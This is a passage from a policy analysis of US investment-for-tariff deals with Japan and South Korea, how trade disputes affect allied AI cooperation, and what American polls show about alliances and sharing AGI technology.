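The Government of Japan's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed on 4 September 2025, lets Trump choose which projects Japan funds from a list recommended by a committee chaired by the US commerce secretary. The committee consults officials from both countries before making its recommendations. Once Trump chooses a project, Japan has at least 45 business days to send the money. Japan may refuse, but it would lose part of its share of the cash, and Trump could raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The Japan Times calls this the "boomerang" clause.

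The United States manages the company that holds each investment. Each country gets an equal share of the cash until Japan has received the interest and the instalment of principal due on its money. After that, 90% of the cash goes to the United States and 10% to Japan.

Suppose Japan puts $20 billion into a power plant for data centres. The plant should last 20 years, the agreed interest rate is 5%, and the plant produces $6 billion of cash in its first year. Japan is due $1 billion in interest and $1 billion in principal that year, so the first $4 billion is split equally to give Japan its $2 billion.

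| First-year cash, before tax | United States | Japan |
|---|---:|---:|
| First $4 billion, split equally | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Remaining $2 billion, split 90 to 10 | $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $3.8 billion | $2.2 billion |

Japan provided all the capital and earns $200 million more than an ordinary lender would. If the plant earns the same amount every year for 20 years, the United States collects $83.6 billion and Japan $36.4 billion, of which $30.5 billion is principal and interest. In a year with only $3 billion of cash, each country gets $1.5 billion. Japan is then $500 million short, which it can recover only if later years are better.

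The memorandum seems to set the threshold for Washington's 90% share separately for each period, so Washington can take that share from the first good year. Officials often describe the arrangement more simply, as an equal split until the investor has its money back and 90 to 10 in Washington's favor afterwards.

South Korea negotiated somewhat better terms for its $350 billion. It pays no more than $20 billion a year, and the committee may recommend only projects it considers commercially reasonable. The cash split applies to $200 billion of the total. The other $150 billion is for shipbuilding, where Korean companies keep all the profits, according to the Korean industry minister quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Auto Tariffs Cut to 15% May Be Retroactive from November 1* (2025).

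The Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) argues that the United States has reason to pick risky projects that might pay extremely well, because it puts in no capital and takes most of the surplus. The institute is a registered agent of a South Korean public body, but the argument follows from the published terms. Seoul has tried to protect itself with a decree that took effect in June and requires Korea's expected share of the returns to cover its principal and interest.

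Much of the money so far is going into energy. Japan's first two rounds were worth up to $109 billion, about a fifth of its pledge, and the third includes a chip plant. South Korea's first project is a $22.3 billion gas-fired power station in Texas, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as part of the power supply that AI needs. South Korea will earn money from the electricity, but it will get no share of the profits if the companies that use the power build AGI and become enormously profitable.

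Allied governments did worse in the tariff deals than allied companies have done by investing on their own. Nippon gets all of US Steel's profits, and SoftBank's stake in OpenAI presumably earns the same return per share as an American investor's. The comparison is a little unfair because Japan and South Korea were also paying for lower tariffs. But a government that buys shares in an AGI company should probably keep the purchase out of any trade negotiation.

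### Linking AI to unrelated demands

An allied AGI agreement would give American interest groups, including those that don't care about AI, a chance to make unrelated demands. Cattle farmers might want Britain to accept more beef, and technology companies might want it to end digital taxes. Even groups with no objection to sharing AI with Britain could get what they want by persuading the White House to hold up the agreement until Britain gives in. An agreement with ten allies would invite ten sets of such demands.

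The British deal is the best evidence that this happens. South Korea's tariff deal is another example, since Seoul had to promise that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them.

But a good deal of cooperation went ahead during the disputes:

- Washington and London agreed to lower tariffs on British medicines on 1 December 2025, about two weeks before Britain confirmed that the technology deal was on hold.
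- Sweden, which Trump had threatened over Greenland, signed its own technology deal four months later, and the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) put it into effect on signature, with no trade condition.
- Several European governments joined Pax Silica, the supply-chain effort, in the month of the threat against French wine.
- The British and American defence departments announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems in September 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), while the digital tax was still in dispute.

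The Swedish case is weaker evidence than it looks because the EU negotiates trade for its members, so Sweden had no tariffs of its own to offer. The text also does not authorise the transfer of classified, controlled or proprietary information, which would include the weights of a frontier model. Defence work seems better protected from trade disputes than commercial agreements, perhaps because the Pentagon wants the results for itself.

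The order of events can't prove that a trade dispute caused a technology deal to fail. The evidence is strong for the British suspension, because the condition was in the text and, according to TechInformed, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, tied the resumption of work to "substantial progress" on trade. The evidence is weak for Britain's loss of early access to AI models. That loss came a month after the tariff threat, but officials gave security reasons and restored the access in October without any public concession on the tax. It is also impossible to know what Japan would have been offered without Trump's tariffs. Deals that officials abandoned before announcing them leave no public record, so the list of surviving cooperation probably gives too optimistic a picture.

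Linking an agreement to other issues can also help it pass. A senator from Iowa may have no interest in giving Britain a share of AI profits, but might vote to do so if British supermarkets had to stock more Iowa beef. Allies can make linked demands too, as the European Parliament did over Greenland.

### Whether allies would believe an American promise

South Korea signed its memorandum in November 2025 and faced a new tariff threat ten weeks later because its parliament had not yet passed a law to fund the investments. Parliament passed the law in March, and South Korea sent the first $2.4 billion in the autumn. *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) reports that after that payment Trump was still threatening higher tariffs, this time to get Seoul to join a gas project in Alaska, and that American trade officials were running an investigation that could lead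 to more tariffs.

This matters more for AGI than for gas because a country that closes its own frontier AI project in exchange for American access can't easily restart it. If the country expects a 10% chance each year that Washington will suspend access, the chance of ten uninterrupted years is only about 35%.

Allies have nevertheless kept signing deals and making payments. South Korea's parliament approved the investment law with support from both parties even though the US Supreme Court had just struck down the tariffs that the deal was supposed to lower, according to *S. Korea Honors $350 Billion US Investment Pledge Despite Nixing of Tariffs*. Korean politicians were probably motivated more by fear of the tariffs the United States could still impose on cars and chips than by trust that it would keep its side of the bargain. Such threats can get an ally to send money, but they are a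 poor way to persuade it to give up its own AI.

The withdrawn Greenland tariff threat is just as ambiguous. Trump backed down within days and never collected the tariff, which is a reason for optimism. But a tariff deal had not prevented the threat, so Denmark could argue that an AI deal might not prevent the next one.

### Public opinion in allied countries

Disputes can also make an agreement unpopular in the countries it is meant to benefit. Canadian voters kept the Liberals in power in April 2025 after a campaign dominated by Trump's tariffs and his talk of annexing Canada. Thousands marched in Copenhagen against his push to acquire Greenland. A Danish government would then struggle to justify to voters putting its hospitals, or its share of an AGI project, under American control.

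The evidence that this has changed technology policy is weaker. In Britain, campaigners have urged Burnham not to trade away the digital tax, and Kirkwood writes that the public largely opposes the data centres on which the deal depends. But people can object to a data centre's noise or water use regardless of who owns it. ABC News' *UK, EU agree deals on trade and youth movement, reshaping post-Brexit relationship* (2026) reports that Britain and the EU agreed on closer trade ties in November 2026. That may be partly a hedge against Washington, but Britain had its own reasons to repair the damage from Brexit. Kyle modelled his proposed technology deal with the EU on the American one.

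Dependence on American AI also limits what angry voters can achieve. Canadians can replace American whiskey with their own, but no Canadian company sells a substitute for the best American models. Public anger is therefore more likely to lead to spending on domestic AI than to a boycott, and that spending could take years to produce results.

### What might continue after Trump

The Greenland threat depended heavily on President Trump. Senators from both parties flew to Copenhagen in January 2026 to reassure the Danes, and no likely successor has made buying the island a priority. The Supreme Court's ruling against the sudden tariffs of April 2025 also prevents future presidents from repeating them under the same law.

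US hostility to digital taxes will probably last. In June 2021 Biden's trade representative announced 25% tariffs on goods from Britain and five other countries over such taxes, then immediately suspended the tariffs to allow negotiations. Senior members of both parties on the Senate Finance Committee have also opposed the taxes for years. A Democratic president might be more patient with London, but would probably raise the same complaint during talks on AI.

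Congress could narrow the laws that still allow tariffs on national security grounds or against unfair trade practices. The Senate voted 51 to 47 in October 2025 to end the emergency behind the April tariffs, with four Republicans joining the Democrats, but the resolution never became law. Biden kept many of Trump's first-term tariffs and eased the ones on allied steel with quotas, so a president from another party may use these powers less aggressively without giving them up.

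The investment deals could be durable, even though Congress never approved them and Trump must choose the projects by January 2029. At $20 billion a year, South Korea's $200 billion will take at least ten years to pay. The next president will inherit half-built power stations in states like Texas, along with a right to 90% of any surplus, and would probably be reluctant to give that right back to Seoul.

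## What Americans tell pollsters about allies and sharing technology

Most Americans, including most Republicans, like their country's alliances. In an Ipsos poll of 1,038 adults in early June 2026, 43% wanted to maintain the American commitment to NATO and 25% wanted to increase it, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Strong Bipartisan Support for NATO Ahead of 2026 Summit* (2026). The Council, a think tank, has polled Americans on foreign policy since 1974.

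This goodwill may not extend to AI. For example, a voter could want American troops to stay in Poland but object to giving Polish ministers a vote on what an American company may release.

### Support for NATO, and for leaving it

The Ronald Reagan Institute, which favours a strong military and American leadership abroad, polled 1,254 adults at about the same time, from 26 May to 3 June. Its *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) gives the exact questions, and the pollsters' memo, *Results from the Reagan Institute Summer Survey* (Shaw, Anderson and Classen, 2026), describes how the parties differed.

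| | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maintain or increase the commitment to NATO (Chicago Council) | 68% | 86% | 55% |
| Favourable view of NATO (Reagan Institute) | 63% | 80% | 52% |
| Would support withdrawing from NATO (Reagan Institute) | 37% | 23% | 56% |

Most Republicans therefore like NATO, but most would also support leaving it. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 63% would support leaving, and close to seven in ten would support using military force to defend a NATO member under attack, so at least about three in ten must hold both views. These views are compatible, since the United States could leave the alliance and still choose to fight for Poland, but many respondents have probably never considered them together.

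*Most Trump supporters still back NATO despite years of Trump's criticism* (Phillips, 2026), a Fox News article, highlighted a result from the same poll that was more favorable to NATO. It reported that 64% of Republicans and 61% of MAGA Republicans thought staying in NATO was important. The pollsters had asked how much keeping the United States in NATO "matters" to the country's security and prosperity. Someone who considers membership an expensive mistake could also say that it matters, so the question about withdrawal is probably a better guide to what Republicans would accept.

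Support for NATO in the Chicago Council's polling has fallen from a peak of 81% in 2022 to 68%, the lowest figure since 1998. Republicans were more supportive of NATO than Democrats until 2002, but Democrats are now more supportive. According to the Reagan Institute's *Summer Survey 2026* (2026), Republican support for withdrawal rose by 10 points between November 2025 and June 2026, and by 14 points among MAGA supporters, while Democrats' views hardly changed. In those months Trump threatened Denmark over Greenland and quarrelled with allies over the war with Iran.

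The newest results come from the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted in the days after the November midterms. Ratings of all of America's allies fell, but majorities still wanted to defend a NATO member if it was attacked. Seven in ten said it was important for the American military to defend Taiwan.

Two pollsters found opposite trends in Republican views of alliances. The Chicago Council found that the share of Republicans who think alliances benefit the United States, either alone or along with its allies, rose from 55% in 2024 to 66% in June 2026. Pew, which surveyed 3,507 adults in March, found that the share of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents who think the country benefits from NATO fell from 49% to 38% in a year, according to Military.com's *NATO Disapproval Hits Record High in New Survey as Alliance Shows Cracks* (2026). These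 findings can both be right, because the Council asked about alliances in general, which include those with Japan and South Korea, while Pew asked about NATO just as Trump was criticising Europeans over Iran. An AI agreement with a list of named countries might therefore win more Republican support than one that politicians present as a NATO project.

### Do voters want allies to pay more?

Rasmussen Reports' *NATO*, from July 2026, found that 62% of voters viewed the alliance favourably but that many thought allies weren't doing enough to help it. The Reagan pollsters asked people to choose between increasing the American military presence in Europe and reducing it while requiring Europeans to do more for their own defence. Respondents split almost evenly, with 43% for the increase and 46% for the reduction, and the parties barely differed.

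The Chicago Council suggests that Republicans may have become more supportive of alliances because allies have agreed to spend more. That is plausible, but another Reagan question gives it only modest support. The pollsters read out five reasons for staying in NATO and asked whether each made people more likely to support membership. Some 60% said they were more likely to after hearing that allies had raised their defence spending at America's insistence, the lowest figure of the five. The highest, 66%, was for the statement that allies give the United States greater access to military manufacturing, technology and equipment.

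This is mildly useful to an ally with something to supply. A Dutch minister might do better by telling Americans about chipmaking machines than about the Dutch defence budget. But the gap between the two reasons is small, and the pollsters read out no arguments against NATO. People who hear only reasons in favour of something tend to say that those reasons persuade them. The question was also about technology going to America, whereas an AGI agreement would send some technology from America to its allies.

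### Selling technology and consulting allies

Only one of the more than 80 questions in the Reagan questionnaire mentions AI. In response to it, 75% of people said they were concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the United States, including 45% who were extremely concerned. None of the questions is about whether Britain or Japan should get American models.

The pollsters asked about a possible trade deal in which the United States would ease restrictions on selling China advanced technology "that could have military uses", and China would provide rare earth minerals and buy more American farm products. The deal was supported by 48% and opposed by 44%. Republicans supported it by 61% to 34%, while only 39% of Democrats and 36% of independents did.

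If most Republicans would accept selling such technology to China, they can hardly object in principle to selling it to Japan. The minerals and farm sales probably helped, because they give Americans a visible return. The result is encouraging for allies that want access, and perhaps for those that want a share of the gains and offer something in exchange. It doesn't show whether Americans would share control, because the deal would give China no say over what American companies do next. Opponents of the deal felt more strongly than supporters, with 24% strongly against it and 15% strongly in favour, so a senator would probably hear more from opponents.

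The 2025 Chicago Council Survey included a question closer to sharing control, about whether the United States should consult its allies before making major foreign policy decisions. Among Democrats, 74% said it should, as did 60% of independents but only 40% of Republicans, according to *US Foreign Policy Consensus Crumbles Under Partisan Pressure*, an account of the Council's findings on the news site BriefGlance. Giving allies a veto over an American AGI would go much further than consulting them, so it would presumably be even less popular with Republicans. But respondents were probably thinking of wars and sanctions, and some might feel differently about a technology that could kill people in every country.

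The Council's June 2026 poll is consistent with these findings. Asked how the United States should generally act when military force is necessary, Republicans split almost equally between acting alone (36%) and acting with NATO, other allies or the UN (35%), while Democrats and independents leaned towards acting with others.

Americans are gloomier about AI than about allies. In July 2026 the Chicago Council found that 51% considered AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next ten years. Only 21% thought its benefits were worth the risks, while 39% thought they were not and 40% said they didn't know enough to judge (El Baz and Bach, 2026, *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*). A majority (52%) said there was too little regulation of AI, a view shared by 60% of Democrats, 54% of non-MAGA Republicans and 40% of MAGA Republicans.

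Fear of AI could raise or lower public support for an agreement with allies. A worried voter might be glad that Canada could help stop a dangerous model, or might want as few governments as possible to have a copy of it. Opinions are also still forming. The share of poll respondents who said they didn't know enough to say how much regulation they wanted fell from 37% to 16% in one year, so any poll on sharing AI could soon be out of date.

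Fear of China helped AUKUS win support from both parties, but that fear may be weakening. In the same July survey, 57% preferred cooperating with Beijing to actively limiting the growth of China's power, up from 40% in 2024 (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, 2026, *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms*). Kafura (2026) finds that a growing number of Republicans agree (*As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). If this continues, "we need allies to beat China" will be a less effective argument for sharing AI, though an agreement that included China might become easier to defend.

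### An experiment on helping allies

America First politicians often complain that alliances are one-sided. YouGov's *Alliances Experiment* (2026) tested whether thinking about what allies owe America changes how much Americans want to help them. From 24 to 27 March, YouGov asked 1,098 adult citizens whether allies should agree to help if the United States asked, and whether the United States should agree to help if allies asked. It randomly chose which question each person saw first.

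Of the people asked first what allies should do for America, 57% said America should help its allies, compared with 51% of those asked the questions in the opposite order. People who have just said allies should help America may feel they ought to offer the same in return. But chance could easily have produced this 6-point difference, since the margin of error is roughly 8 points with about 550 people in each group and allowing for YouGov's weighting. The order had almost no effect on answers about what allies should do for America (52% and 54%).

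The differences between the parties were much larger than the effect of the experiment:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allies should help if the United States asks | 39% | 73% |
| The United States should help if allies ask | 60% | 58% |

Republicans expected more from allies than they were willing to give, which fits the complaint about free-riding. Democrats were willing to give more than they expected from allies, though surely not all of them believe that allies owe America nothing. YouGov asked during the war with Iran, which 78% of Democrats considered unjustified, so many of them probably took the first question to be about helping Trump fight it.

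Only 44% of all respondents thought the United States needed help from its allies, while 57% thought its allies needed American help. An ally that wants a share of AGI in return for its supplies would first have to tell Americans that those supplies matter.

A better experiment for this purpose would describe an AI agreement and randomly vary what the ally gets. Some people would read that Britain could use an American model, others that it would receive 5% of the profits, and others that it could veto a release. Pollsters could also vary whether Trump or a leading Democrat supported the agreement. To measure a difference between two versions to within 5 percentage points, they would need almost 800 people for each version, and more if they weighted the responses. Three kinds of deal and two endorsers make six versions, so the survey would need about 4,600 people before weighting, which would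 be expensive but feasible.

### How much the wording matters

In the Reagan survey, 53% favoured acquiring Greenland "to provide the U.S. with critical minerals and increased access to the Arctic". The pollsters then told half of the sample that Greenland belonged to a NATO ally, and offered the view that the United States already had the access it needed. Support fell to 33%. Answers to a question about AI could shift at least as much with the wording. A large majority would probably say yes to "Should the United States work with allies to keep powerful AI safe?" and only a small minority to "Should foreign governments be able to stop an American company from releasing its product?", although both questions could describe Forethought's plan.

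The answers offered also affect the results. The Reagan question on troops in Europe offered only an increase or a decrease, and 46% chose a decrease. The Chicago Council asked about troops in Germany and let people choose to keep the existing ones, and 34% wanted to reduce or withdraw them.

The support that polls find for NATO depends on how easily respondents can give no opinion. The Reagan Institute found 63% favourable, with 11% who didn't know. YouGov's *Foreign Policy* (2026), a poll of 1,107 people in early March, found 53% favourable and 27% who didn't know. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, found 38% favourable, 18% unfavourable and 44% with no view. NATO is 77 years old and constantly in the news, so people would have far weaker opinions about an AGI partnership they had first heard of during the interview.

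Americans also know little about the allies who would be part of a sharing arrangement. In the March YouGov poll, 59% had no opinion of Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, and 58% had none of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared with 13% for Vladimir Putin. In YouGov's April poll, *NATO* (2026), 35% didn't know whether it had been right to let Finland and Sweden into NATO, though the Senate had approved both almost unanimously.

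Some people will also agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable. In the Reagan survey, 61% said the United States should be "more engaged and take the lead" in international events, while 65% agreed that it would be better off withdrawing from international affairs and concentrating on problems at home. At least a quarter of the sample must have given both answers. The first question also combines engagement with leadership, and a voter who wants America to take the lead may see an allied veto as the opposite of leading.

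### How far Republicans follow Trump

Party loyalty has quickly changed answers about foreign policy. In May 2024, when Biden was president, 48% of Republicans wanted the United States to be more engaged and take the lead. By June 2026, under Trump, 71% did, as did 76% of MAGA supporters. Support among Democrats fell from 65% to 55% in the last year of that period. It is more likely that respondents took the question to be about whether they wanted more of what the current president was doing than that so many had changed their basic philosophy.

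The Republican majority for selling technology to China may have a similar cause. The pollsters didn't say that the deal was Trump's, but the previous question asked whether his administration was too tough on China, so respondents already had him in mind. They might have answered differently if a Democratic president had proposed the deal.

The Annenberg survey separated Republicans who think of themselves mainly as Trump supporters from those who identify mainly with the party. Among the Trump supporters, 22% thought NATO membership benefited American security at least moderately, compared with 47% of those who identify with the party. This suggests that an allied AI deal is politically riskier for a Republican senator who depends on Trump's supporters in a primary than for one who depends on traditional Republicans. It doesn't prove that Trump persuaded his supporters, because people who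 already disliked NATO may have been drawn to him.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The American Political Environment Is Ripe for a New Foreign Policy Vision* argues that Trump has moved Republicans to the right on immigration but has not persuaded most of them to accept other central parts of America First. After years of his attacks on NATO, 55% of Republicans still want to maintain or increase the US commitment to it. The Council also cites a poll in which 85% of Americans opposed using military force to take Greenland. I think the Council is right about long-standing alliances, on which people have had decades to form a view, but this evidence is much less reassuring about a new institution that nobody knows.

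A president's support can also put off the other party. Pew's March survey found that 63% of Americans were not confident that Trump could make good decisions about working with NATO (Pew Research Center, 2026). Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of each party supports an AI agreement, and Trump's endorsement then raises Republican support by 15 points and lowers Democratic support by 10. Because the parties are about the same size, total support would rise by only about 2 points, but the agreement would become a partisan issue, which would be a serious problem for a treaty.

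### Foreign policy leaders and the public

People who work on foreign policy support an active American role in the world much more than the public does. In 2026, the University of Texas and the Chicago Council surveyed 449 of them from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks, interest groups, the media and universities. *US Foreign Policy Leaders Say America Should Take an Active Role* (Busby, Tama and Monten, 2026) reports that 93% wanted the United States to be active in world affairs, including 98% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. About 60% of the public said the same in 2025. Respondents also strongly agreed across party lines on supporting NATO and using force to defend European allies.

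Leaders might therefore offer allies more than voters would, though perhaps not on issues where Trump has taken a clear position. On those issues, Republican leaders' views are very similar to Republican voters'. In the leaders' survey, 58% of Republicans called the war with Iran the correct decision, and in the public survey 63% of Republicans called it worth fighting. On tariffs, 53% of Republican leaders and 56% of Republican voters thought they were good for the economy. The questions weren't identical, but the figures suggest that expertise doesn't stop people from following their party's leader. If Trump rejected an allied AI agreement, many Republican experts would probably find reasons to agree with him.

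The leaders' survey is a poor guide to how Congress would vote, because it includes professors and journalists, who don't vote on treaties. It also groups people by party, so it can't show how many Republican leaders are restrainers, prioritizers or primacists. Busby and colleagues point out that the leaders surveyed are likely to advise the 2028 presidential candidates, so their views matter more for an agreement that a future president might negotiate than for one negotiated under Trump.

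### Would voters stop a deal?

Few Americans would decide their vote on an agreement about who may use an AI model. In July 2026, 37% said that inflation and the cost of living mattered most to their vote in the midterms, followed by government corruption and control of Congress at 19% each. Only 2% named the war with Iran, in which American forces were fighting, and even fewer would probably name an AI agreement.

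A 2% share of voters can still decide a close race, because the margin changes by 4 points if they switch from one candidate to the other. A foreign policy can also hurt a party without being anyone's main concern. In the Chicago Council's polling, 86% said the Iran war was bad for the cost of living, and Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' defeat in November. An AI agreement would be much more dangerous for the politicians who signed it if voters blamed it for higher electricity bills or lost jobs. Participants in discussions that CFR (2026) held around the country said Americans are more willing to cooperate with other countries when they feel they are doing well themselves, though CFR describes this evidence as anecdotal.

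Voters would almost certainly let allies use American models. Most like the allies, most Republicans accept technology sales even to China, and a licence for a British laboratory would rarely make the evening news. I expect voters to follow their leaders on sharing gains. An opponent could easily make an advertisement about sending AI profits to foreigners, but a president who had obtained factories or minerals in return would have a good answer, and his own party's voters would probably believe him.

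Public reaction to shared control is the hardest to predict and would depend heavily on the form it took. Democratic voters might accept a joint safety panel or a duty to consult, and Republicans might accept either if Trump proposed it. Most Republicans would initially oppose a veto for foreign governments, judging by how few want to consult allies at all. An agreement could also fail without much action by voters, because senators worried about a primary could vote against it before most of the public had heard of it.
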